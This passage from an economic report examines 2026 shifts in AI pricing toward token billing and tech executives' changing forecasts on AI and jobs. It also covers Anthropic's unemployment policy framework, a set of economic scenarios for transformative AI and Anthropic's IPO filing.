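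The early results were good for Microsoft. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported that business licences for GitHub Copilot were still growing and that Copilot revenue "accelerated over 60%" from the previous quarter. The new billing had applied for only one month of that quarter, so it cannot account for all of the increase. In October Nadella said that GitHub's agents were using more than twice as many credits as before the change. Microsoft had also added usage billing to Copilot Cowork, which carries out multi-step office tasks, and the number of Copilot customers using credits rose by over 75% in a quarter. Growth in Microsoft 365 seats slipped from 6% to 5%, which Hood attributed partly to weaker sales work.

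The two companies ended up with different answers to the question of who pays when customers use more AI than expected.

| Product | What the customer pays | Who bears the cost of heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Agentforce, from late 2024 | $2 per conversation | Salesforce, if conversations run long |
| Agentforce, credits from May 2025 | $0.10 per action | Customer |
| Agentforce, unlimited agreement | Fixed fee for two or three years | Salesforce |
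| GitHub Copilot for business, to May 2026 | $19 per user, with a request allowance | Mostly GitHub |
| GitHub Copilot for business, from June 2026 | $19 per user, including $19 of tokens | Customer |

Size may explain some of the difference. Microsoft needed to stop losing money on programmers who already used the product heavily. Salesforce was still persuading cautious buyers to start, and a surprise bill would have put them off.

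### OpenAI, Anthropic and the token bill

The AI labs already charged developers by the token, but they also sold companies subscriptions at a flat fee per person. That began to change in the first half of 2026. In June, Inside Retail carried a Reuters report that AI firms were moving from flat subscriptions to usage pricing, but the report didn't date the switch for OpenAI or Anthropic. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic changed its billing before or after Amodei began talking in May about people becoming ten times as productive. Either way, the change was a matter of degree for Anthropic, which had been selling tokens throughout.

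Harold Byun, who runs BlueRock, a start-up that helps companies run AI safely, said the new licences "caught a lot of people by surprise" and that customers reported going 20% to 30% over budget straight afterwards. Uber reportedly spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months after employees rushed to use coding tools, and then capped their use. Until recently, some companies had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", on the theory that heavy use meant high productivity.

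Bills rose even though tokens got cheaper, because agents take more steps and read longer inputs than chat assistants. If the price per token halves while the number of tokens triples, the task costs 50% more.

The research firm Gartner forecast that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. An employer would then spend roughly twice as much on each programmer, so each would have to produce about twice as much to justify it. If total output stayed the same, the employer would have to halve its number of programmers just to bring spending back to where it started.

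Customers should resist token prices most where AI works alongside staff, because the employer pays for both. They should resist much less where AI replaces staff, since the token bill in the support example is less than 2% of the wages saved. Uber, for example, overspent on tools for people it continued to employ. This is a problem for executives who promise that AI will make workers more productive without replacing them, because customers look hardest at the bill for that use. Unless the extra output brings in revenue, a finance chief who wants to pay for the tokens may look for savings in payroll.

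Companies could also switch to cheaper models. According to a Citi note cited by Inside Retail, Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens in June 2026, against an average of $4 for leading models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends each task to the model the customer chooses, open-source models' share of tokens rose from 34% in January to 65% in June. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to shop around, so the shift among large companies was probably smaller. Many of them worried about the security of Chinese models, particularly for sensitive work such as cybersecurity.

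Software executives encouraged the search for savings. Nadella and others argued that smaller, cheaper models could do a large share of companies' work, and Microsoft was developing such models. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, urged the labs to charge now what they expected tokens to cost in a few years. OpenAI was reportedly considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them too. Christopher Brown, a financial adviser at Synovus Securities, predicted a price war as the two labs competed to go public first.

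The pressure did not lower every price. In October 2026 Hood told investors that Microsoft's revenue per token was rising in Foundry, its service for companies that build on AI models, even though revenue there from open-source models had grown tenfold in a year. Customers were using cheap models for some of the work but still paying high prices for the rest.

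## May to July 2026: executives soften their forecasts

Between 5 May and 6 July 2026, while finance chiefs were questioning their token bills, five prominent technology executives made hopeful statements about work. Much of the press treated these as a single retreat from earlier warnings about job loss. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, wrote that the two men were "admitting they were wrong". Altman did admit this, but Amodei didn't, and a month later he warned again that AI might destroy jobs permanently.

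| Date | Who | Earlier forecast | Statement in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment of 10% to 20% | If AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% expands | Emphasis; he withdrew nothing |
| 26 May | Altman | Whole classes of jobs would disappear and others would appear | "Delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs | Reversed, with a reservation |
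| 8 June | Suleyman | Most professional tasks automated within 12 to 18 months | AI will help with tasks, not replace roles | Qualified |
| 17 June | Bezos | None at issue | AI will create a labour shortage | Nothing; he was disputing other people's forecasts |
| Reported 6 July | Zuckerberg | AI would write most of Meta's code | More jobs, if companies use AI in the right way | Nothing withdrawn; his forecasts were about code |

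### Amodei and the remaining tenth

Amodei's remark in New York rested on the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. If AI does 90% of a job instantly, the worker still has to do the remaining 10%, and can finish at most 1/0.1, or ten, times as much work. If the worker also has to check the AI's output, and this takes a tenth of the time that the automated work used to take, each job needs 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, and productivity rises to about 5.3 times its original level.

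Neither figure measures how many people keep their jobs. Under the condition in the first section, a tenfold rise in productivity keeps everyone employed only if customers buy ten times as much.

That condition is harder to meet if AI moves as fast as Amodei warns. His 2025 forecast covered at most five years, and sales would have to rise by 58% a year to grow tenfold in that time. Consumption of cotton cloth, Bessen's success story, grew a hundredfold over the nineteenth century, which is less than 5% a year.

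According to Lichtenberg, Amodei said companies "have a choice" between doing the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with the same resources, "but that requires creativity". He and Dimon supported some form of help with lost wages and government-funded retraining. Dimon suggested the American programme for workers displaced by the NAFTA trade agreement as a model, but acknowledged that it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get.

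Amodei's January essay had already covered the 90% stage and the choice between saving money and doing more. In May he left out the final stage, in which machines do nearly everything.

### Altman's admission and the share sales

Altman spoke by video link to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney on 26 May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". But he defended having raised the risk, which he said "still may" happen. His remarks to bankers in July 2025 gave no figure or deadline for job losses, so nobody else could have shown that he was wrong.

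His reason was personal. He had let an AI answer his email and Slack messages, with a note that it was "Sam's AI", but went back to answering some of them himself because people care about dealing with other people. This is weak evidence about the jobs in question. People value a message from the head of OpenAI because it comes from him, but someone who asks a bank to replace a lost card mostly wants the card. In 2025, Altman himself gave customer support as an example of work that AI could take over completely. Junior analysts spend much of their time on documents and spreadsheets, and they have fewer personal relationships to protect them than their managers do.

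Altman cited no employment figures. The bank hosting him had announced that AI was replacing some of its jobs, as had other large employers, including HSBC, Standard Chartered and Amazon.

He also criticised some other AI companies, saying they "advocate or talk about" a jobs apocalypse that he did not expect. The same week, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was a "real possibility" of AI displacing human labour "at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described the leading AI executives as splitting into "warring camps".

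Both labs were moving towards selling shares to the public. The week before Altman's remark, Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially within weeks. A confidential filing lets the US regulator review a draft of the S-1, the document required for a share sale, before investors see it. Reuters had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI might seek a valuation of $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion.

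Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* reported that the softer language came just before both companies' rumoured share sales and during a surge of public hostility to AI. The timing fits Altman's statements better than Anthropic's. Amodei's hopeful remark came as a share sale approached, but so did Olah's warning and Amodei's gloomy June essay.

### Suleyman and the word "tasks"

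In an 8 June interview on Decoder, a podcast from the technology news site The Verge, Suleyman was asked about his February forecast. "I said 'tasks' in the quote that you've just said," he replied, according to CXM World's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction that AI Will Displace White Collar*. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Suleyman expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, not replace their roles.

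He was right that the February sentence was about tasks. TechRadar's *I think we're going to have a human-level performance* quotes it in full. Suleyman's June version was clearer, but it was also a weaker forecast, because in February he had said that AI would "fully" automate most of those tasks, and people don't need help with tasks that AI does alone.

Automating tasks rather than whole jobs protects workers less than Suleyman implied. If AI takes over tasks that fill more than half of accountants' working time, their firm must do more than twice as much accounting to keep them all busy. Suleyman's original deadline falls between February and August 2027. If he stands by it, he needs to explain why demand for legal and accounting work would more than double. Otherwise, he withdrew more of his forecast in June than he admitted.

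Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* reported the AI chief's clarification alongside Nadella's call, at a Microsoft conference, for companies to treat AI agents like human employees. Customers who do so are likely to compare an agent with a person rather than with a task.

### Bezos and Zuckerberg

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and former chief executive, was more optimistic than any of them. At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 17 June, he said he "totally" disagreed that AI would make people redundant and that "AI is going to create a labor shortage", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bezos says AI will create labor shortages, not unemployment* (2026). He argued that people have "an endless set of things to invent" and are limited only by what they can do, according to Fox Business' *Jeff Bezos predicts AI will create a labor shortage*.

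Huang had made much the same argument a year earlier. It gives good reason to expect that demand for new products won't run out, but it implies a shortage of workers only if a lack of people still limits production. If AI can do the inventing and most of the making, chips, electricity and raw materials will be scarce instead. Amodei and Bezos could therefore agree that there are endless things to invent and still disagree about whether people or AI would do the work.

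A labour shortage would show up as more vacancies than job seekers and faster pay growth. In mid-2026, US job openings roughly equalled the number of unemployed people, so there was no clear sign of a shortage. CP24's *AI will lead to labour shortages, Bezos says in optimistic talk* (2026) noted that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate roles since late 2025, partly because of efficiency gains from AI. Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had forecast a smaller corporate workforce. His forecast is compatible with Bezos's, because one company can shrink during a national labour shortage.

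PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*, summarising a Wall Street Journal article of 6 July, reports Zuckerberg's view that "in theory there should be more jobs in the future, not less", provided that companies raise their workers' productivity faster than they automate work. Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs in May.

His condition is not enough, because making people more productive also reduces the number needed for the same work. Suppose AI automates half of a job and doubles the speed at which people do the other half. Each unit of output then needs a quarter of the labour, so customers must buy four times as much to keep headcount steady. With automation alone, they would need to buy twice as much. Jobs grow only if sales grow faster than output per worker, and Zuckerberg did not mention sales.

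In the same article, the MIT economist David Autor suggested that executives may have noticed the labour market was changing less than they expected, or realised it was "simply bad business" to say their product would destroy the economy.

### What chief executives told EY

The Journal's article also cited a survey by EY-Parthenon, the strategy consulting arm of the accounting firm EY. The survey results don't support PYMNTS's description of them, which said the share of chief executives who thought AI would lead to "major job losses" fell from 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026.

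| Survey | What the chief executives expected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| November to December 2024 | Investment in AI will reduce headcount | 46% |
| December 2025 | Investment in AI will reduce headcount | 24% |
| March to April 2026 | "Reducing hiring in certain roles" over three years | 20% |

The first two figures come from an EY (2026) press release that compared them directly. They refer to headcount reductions of any size. EY's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026) gives the wording behind the 20%, and none of the answer options mentions layoffs. A company can hire fewer people in certain roles while its total headcount grows. Respondents could also choose at most two answers from a list that included redesigning roles (44%) and large-scale reskilling (42%), so anyone who expected all three changes had to leave one out. EY's *Geopolitics tops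 the CEO agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability* (2026) nevertheless compares the 20% with the 46% and describes both groups as expecting less hiring.

EY's *How can a strategic transformation mindset unlock long-term value?* (2025) shows that the survey ran from 12 November to 9 December 2024. EY published the results in January, which explains the different dates given for the 46%.

The fall from 46% to 24% is still large. The share of chief executives expecting AI to reduce headcount had almost halved by December 2025, a month before Amodei published his long argument for mass displacement and two months before Suleyman made his 18-month forecast. The final survey ended before Amodei's remark on 5 May. If one group followed the other, the technology executives followed their customers. EY, which also has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on reorganising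 around AI, concluded that the real risk was a growing skills gap.

### Amodei's June essay

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made proposals in five areas where he thinks AI is moving faster than governments: public safety, the economy, scientific regulation, civil liberties and international relations. The best-known proposal, modelled on aviation safety, would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their release. In the section on the economy, he returns to jobs.

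Amodei suspects that powerful AI will make growth easy and sharing it hard, and that the economy could end up "stuck on the hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Governments usually assume instead that growth is hard to achieve and that reducing inequality means giving up some of it. He calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" but says he does not want to be a "prophet of doom". He says he gave his warnings so that governments and companies could prepare, and that Anthropic encourages customers to do more with the staff they have instead of only cutting costs.

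He also points to teams of a few people that have built businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This is good evidence that AI creates businesses, but weaker evidence that it creates jobs, because these businesses employ so few people.

Amodei then warns of "a decent possibility" that AI will cause "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts. He writes that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. In a footnote, he adds that the pace of AI may overwhelm the usual ways economies adapt, including the Jevons paradox, which he had invoked on stage the month before.

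Amodei has held the same two beliefs throughout, so it is too simple to say he reversed his position. He believes that AI multiplies what people can do while part of the work remains theirs, and that this stage may not last. He stressed the first belief to bankers, who might buy Claude, and the second to policymakers. But the June essay has no equivalent of "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", no unemployment forecast and no deadline for job losses. He was still warning about the same danger, but in a form that is much harder to check.

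Amodei rejected the view, which he said was popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". He thought people were worried because they could see that the risks were real, and he did not join the other executives in trying to reassure them.

He thinks a response has to give people both an income and a sense of purpose, and that policy can do little about the second except buy time. His proposals start with better data on displacement. They also include training grants, help with matching workers to jobs, and two measures aimed directly at job losses:

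- **Wage insurance** pays people who take a lower-paid job some or all of the difference from their old salary.
- **Retention incentives** are tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs.

If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he expects a significant share of workers to need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. In 2025 he had named a tax rate, 3% of AI revenue, and who would pay it, but the essay specifies neither.

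In the earlier support department example, suppose the 800 people who lost $4,000-a-month jobs all find work at $3,000. Wage insurance that made up the whole difference would cost $800,000 a month, while the employer spends $60,000 a month on tokens. Even a tax that took all of the AI lab's revenue from this employer would cover less than 8% of the insurance. Most of the money would have to come from the employer, which saves $3.2 million a month in wages, or from general taxation.

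### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework for the United States alongside the essay. The company says it cannot forecast AI's abilities even a few years ahead, so it proposes responses to three levels of unemployment.

| Level | Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts, extended in stages to all working-age adults, which could hold shares in AI companies | Wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier licensing rules, job matching |
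| Tier 2 | About 10% | Unemployment insurance that lasts longer automatically when unemployment is high | Support for the worst-hit industries, payments for basic needs, rules on the pace of displacement |
| Tier 3 | Above historical peaks | Income support for a large share of workers | Possibilities only: basic income, a public wealth fund, new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |

US unemployment was 4.2% in June, below the first level, but Anthropic wants governments to start on the Tier 1 measures now. The accounts need years to grow, so they wouldn't help anyone who loses a job soon.

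In 2025, Amodei gave Axios a forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment. The low end of that range falls in Tier 2. Whether the high end reaches Tier 3 depends on which peak Anthropic means. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, the highest monthly figure since the official series began in 1948, but economists put the 1933 rate at about 25%.

American research suggests that wage insurance pays for itself by getting people back to work sooner, but Anthropic acknowledges that Canadian and German studies were less encouraging. Tax credits for keeping staff can preserve jobs in a crisis, but they can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. In the support department, cutting a job saves the employer $4,000 a month, so a credit would prevent the cut only if the credit plus the value of the person's new work came to at least that much. A modest credit would therefore save jobs only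 where the employer already had new work worth nearly $4,000 a month per person.

At the Tier 2 level of disruption, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives for firms that "manage the pace of displacement". It wants these to apply to everyone, because a company that slows down alone "simply cedes the market". An AI lab that charges by usage would probably sell less under such rules, so the proposal is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says. But the commitment requires nothing of Anthropic while unemployment is near 4%, and the company doesn't specify whether the rules would bind AI labs, the employers that use their products, or both.

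Anthropic also accepts that some measures designed for a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting slump, by strengthening the link between work and income when society needed to loosen it. It expects to phase out some Tier 1 and Tier 2 measures if conditions move towards Tier 3. Governments would have to judge early on whether job losses were temporary, which the first figures may not show.

The company says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for unemployment above historical peaks. Its list of possible revenue sources includes levies on AI use measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, so the token tax Amodei suggested in 2025 remains one option among several.

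The framework repeats Amodei's denial more bluntly: "We are not seeking job displacement." Anthropic pledged $350 million in a summary with the same title as his essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Of this, $200 million would pay for research trials and evaluations of promising policies, and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme. The OpenResearch basic income trial paid participants about $40 million over three years, so the research fund could cover the payments in about five such trials.

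### McCrory's essay

In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay on X, drawing on 18 months of the company's research. He wrote that he did not see a significant impact of AI on the US labour market and did not expect unemployment to be "noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg described Anthropic as "publicly straddling two positions".

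McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts are only narrowly compatible. McCrory's covers the year to July 2027, while Amodei's, made in 2025, runs to May 2030. Unemployment would have to rise by almost six percentage points in under three years to reach 10% by then. It rose by five points in 22 months during the financial crisis that began in late 2007, so Amodei's milder case would require a shock of roughly that size, starting by about mid-2028.

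Their explanations are harder to reconcile. McCrory thinks AI has had little effect because its abilities are uneven. He found no occupation on the US government's list in which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. People with more expertise also get better results from it. He therefore sees AI as a tool that adds to what skilled workers can do, while Amodei sees it as a general substitute for labour. Amodei addressed this unevenness in his January essay, arguing that AI labs train each new model to fill the gaps left by the last. McCrory's evidence is about how people use current models, so it can't rule that out. He also acknowledges that if AI begins to automate innovation, standard economic models permit far more extreme outcomes.

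They agree most closely on young workers. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people in highly exposed occupations had softened over the previous year. Anthropic's June framework opens with a similar finding about entry-level workers and cites a study that McCrory co-wrote.

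## August to December 2026: economic scenarios, a stock-market filing and current positions

Two months after his essay, McCrory and four other economists released *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Their model traces the US economy to the start of 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI, and it can produce both McCrory's calm outlook and something close to Amodei's 2025 warning. Anthropic's research institute published the paper, though the economists state that the views are their own. They call the scenarios illustrations and "attach no probabilities to them".

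### How the model turns AI use into job losses

The model divides workers into two groups, and AI directly affects only those in "cognitive" occupations. These cover management, professional, sales and office work, and employ 62.4% of American workers. The division is crude. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, gives nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into, but the paper puts healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, in the same cognitive group as programmers.

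Six inputs separate the scenarios most clearly.

| Input, value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (*R*): share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use (*U*): how often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain (*G*): productivity gain when they do, in logarithms | 0.30 (35%) | 0.45 (57%) | 0.80 (123%) |
| Automation (*A*): share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
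| New tasks (*N*) for people, per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of a cognitive worker's job search outside cognitive work | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Reach multiplied by use gives the share of the economy's work done with AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30% depending on the scenario. Korinek and colleagues estimate that the share was 1.4% in mid-2026. It would therefore have to almost triple in three and a half years to match the modest scenario, and grow about 21-fold to match the extreme one.

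To a first approximation, the model's fall in cognitive employment is

0.6 × *RU* × [*A*(1 − *N*) + ½(1 − *A*)*G*].

The first term in the brackets is the work that AI takes over, minus the new tasks that go to people. The second is the labour saved where AI only assists. The formula includes 0.6 because people who leave cognitive work have to find jobs in the other group, which is about 0.6 times as large. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives a fall of about 4.5%. The full simulation, which counts from mid-2026 and includes delays in hiring and pay, gives 3.9%. The formula understates large changes, giving 17% for the extreme scenario compared with 21.5% in the simulation.

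The ½ in the formula, which matters a great deal to the argument among executives, comes from an assumed elasticity of 0.5. When AI makes a task cheaper, customers buy more of it, but only enough to use up half the labour saved. Bessen's threshold for keeping jobs was an elasticity of 1. By choosing 0.5, Korinek and colleagues rule out the Jevons paradox for work that AI assists, although they note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Some economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all.

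The assumption about new tasks matters even more in the extreme scenario. If AI created one new task for every two it automated, roughly the US rate from 1987 to 2017, the formula would give a 9% fall in cognitive employment instead of 17%. Assuming no new tasks means accepting Amodei's January argument that AI would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared.

Wages depend on how fast companies can add capital, here mostly computing power. If they could add it without limit, workers would get the whole gain in the substantial scenario, and wages would end up about 5.5% higher than without AI. Because data centres take time to build, their owners collect part of the gain, and the average wage rises by only about 2%.

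Pay for cognitive work also falls too slowly to keep everyone employed. In a year, firms make half of the pay cut that would be needed, and they lay off people they would employ only at the lower wage. Those people then look for work in occupations where their experience is of little use.

### The three scenarios in numbers

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
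| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
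| Overall unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, about 22 million people in a labour force of 170 million lose cognitive jobs. About 8 million of them find work in other occupations, and unemployment rises by about 14 million. In the substantial scenario, roughly two in three of those who lose cognitive jobs find work in other occupations.

The 11.9% figure depends on how quickly pay falls. With the same AI, if cognitive pay adjusted at once, overall unemployment would be 3.1%, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI. If pay barely moved, unemployment would reach 15.2%, and those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI. An executive could therefore correctly say that AI had caused no mass unemployment even if office salaries had fallen sharply.

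In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income is 45% instead of about 60%, but the economy is a third larger, so workers as a group earn about as much as they would without AI. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, close to the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. That is about $4 trillion a year. The 3% token tax Amodei suggested in 2025, applied to the $3 trillion of AI revenue he imagined, would cover about 2% of it.

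The public's expectations fall in the middle. A survey of 10,980 American adults in August asked what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it. With their answers as inputs, the model's median result was 4.6% unemployment in 2030, the same as in the substantial scenario.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out several effects that could make the extreme scenario worse. In the model, people who lose their jobs don't cut their spending, so layoffs in one industry never cause layoffs in another. The model also assumes that someone who moves from law to construction immediately earns a builder's full wage, though studies of past layoffs found that displaced workers typically lost 10% to 20% of their pay.

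The model also leaves out advanced robots, which is odd for the extreme scenario because Anthropic says it would probably require AI that improves itself. If Amodei is right that better AI would speed up the development of robots, they might soon threaten the occupations that absorb displaced office workers, where pay is a third higher than it would be without AI.

Other omissions have less certain effects. Korinek and colleagues leave out recessions, policy responses and the possibility that AI does research that speeds up its own development, except as reflected in the inputs they choose. Anthropic reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

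In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek says he expects to see "in the next year or two" how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing. The three paths start from the same point in mid-2026 and separate mostly after 2027. McCrory's July forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year is therefore compatible with all three.

### The extreme scenario beside Amodei's forecast

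The extreme scenario supports the low end of Amodei's 2025 forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment better than the high end. Unemployment reaches 11.9% a few months before his five-year window ends in May 2030, but it stays below 20% even with the stickiest wages that Korinek and colleagues tested. Reaching the low end still requires AI to do nearly half of all cognitive work, mostly without people, and to create no new tasks for them.

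Amodei's other figure, half of entry-level white-collar jobs, has no equivalent in the model, which treats all cognitive workers as identical. The 21.5% job loss in the extreme scenario covers managers and senior lawyers as well as trainees. It would equal half of all entry-level jobs only if about 43% of cognitive jobs were entry-level. If the share is smaller, the extreme scenario involves more job losses than he forecast.

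Suleyman's February forecast that AI would fully automate most professional tasks by August 2027 at the latest went further than either. The paper's growth curve implies that, on the extreme path, AI affects about 40% of cognitive tasks by then and doesn't reach half until early 2028. Even in those tasks, people still do much of the work without AI.

Press reports in November 2026 were still repeating Amodei's two figures, both from his May 2025 interview. He defended the time frame in his January essay and warned of lasting job loss in June without giving a number, so the November reports are not evidence that he renewed the forecast. Anthropic's newer numbers come from the September scenarios, which are not forecasts and are not Amodei's own.

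### What Anthropic told investors about jobs and hostility

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October, after submitting a confidential draft on 1 June. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty that most companies selling shares don't have. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct", a group that would seem to include workers who lose their jobs to Claude.

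Anthropic's filing presents job displacement mainly as a risk to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that it treats catastrophe and rogue AI agents the same way. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants a second document that covers the harm to everyone else, though he has a stake in the idea because he runs a public register of such harms.

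Job displacement could cost shareholders money, for example through taxes. The 3% token tax Amodei suggested would have taken about $490 million of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

The length of the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how worried the company is. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the filing's 69,800 words on risk with 15,600 in Meta's. Companies list risks partly so that investors can't later claim the company hid them, and a long list doesn't show which risks are likely.

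*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a broader warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" in ways that harm society. This resembles the "hyper-inequality" in Amodei's June essay. Hostility towards the company matters to investors because it can reduce sales. Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Nolan also highlights Amodei's personal reputation as a risk.

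According to Chakravorti, Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". That gives Amodei, its chief executive, good reason to avoid figures and dates in his warnings. But new shareholders would have little power to quiet him, because Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as playing down the dangers so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. He also said its core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, which Anthropic tells investors it must achieve to keep up with rivals. In September, Anthropic had said that the same development would probably be required for the extreme scenario, which its economists associate with 11.9% unemployment. That scenario would also require customers to adopt the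 AI quickly and few new tasks to appear.

### Usage and subscriptions

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) attributes "much of" the business to usage but gives no percentage, so the split between usage and subscriptions is uncertain.

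Other figures point towards payment by use. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 organisations and "prosumers", or heavy individual users, each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September. That is more than $8,000 a month, far above any ordinary subscription for one person, so the individuals are almost certainly paying by use, though an organisation could spend that much on seats alone. Before the filing, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimated that businesses provided roughly 80% of revenue and predicted that subscriptions would disappear. OpenAI got about three-quarters of its revenue from consumers in late 2024.

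Anthropic also spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. Some of this pays for training new models, but every heavy user on a flat fee adds to the bill. The same problem led GitHub to start charging for tokens.

The split matters for jobs because the two kinds of customer use Claude differently. Korinek and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 data, in which about half of the use in the Claude.ai app looked like automation, meaning that the person handed over the task. The share was about three-quarters in the interface that developers pay for by the token, which is already the level that the substantial scenario assumes for 2030. As revenue moves from subscriptions to tokens, Anthropic probably earns more from work that AI does alone.

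### Where the companies stood in the autumn

The other companies entered the autumn with positions that their leaders had set out earlier, in some cases much earlier.

| Company | Position on AI and jobs | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman: a "jobs apocalypse" is unlikely but "still may" happen | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | No forecast of its own; three scenarios, with displacement listed as a risk to investors | September and October 2026 |
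| Microsoft | Suleyman: AI will help with tasks, not replace roles | June 2026 |
| Amazon | Jassy: a smaller corporate workforce in the next few years | June 2025 |
| Google | Pichai: society must work through disruption, and no job is safe | December 2025 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: more jobs, if companies raise productivity faster than they automate | Reported July 2026 |
| Nvidia | Huang: the forecast of 50% losses is "ridiculous" | May 2026 |
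| Salesforce | Benioff: not worried that smaller workforces will mean fewer subscriptions | December 2025 |

Jassy's forecast covers only Amazon's own offices, and Benioff's remark concerns only Salesforce's sales, so neither is a view on national employment.

Microsoft's position is the least clear, because Nadella urged companies to treat AI agents like employees in the same month that Suleyman said AI would not replace roles. Google's message is also mixed. In addition to Pichai's warning, James Manyika, another Google executive, explained why a task is much easier to automate than a job, according to Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. The September model can't test his point because it has no jobs made up of several tasks. It measures how much work AI takes over and assumes that employment changes accordingly.

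The model is more useful for comparing the other positions. Huang and Zuckerberg are in effect predicting many new tasks, or demand that grows faster than productivity. Altman doubts an apocalypse because people care about dealing with other people, which amounts to predicting less use of AI and less automation. The labour shortage that Bezos predicted in June appears even in the extreme scenario, where pay outside cognitive occupations ends up a third higher than without AI because employers there can't find enough workers, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

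## The companies' own layoffs and the reasons they gave

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Salesforce cut jobs while their executives debated what AI would do to other people's jobs. Only Salesforce said plainly that AI had taken over the work.

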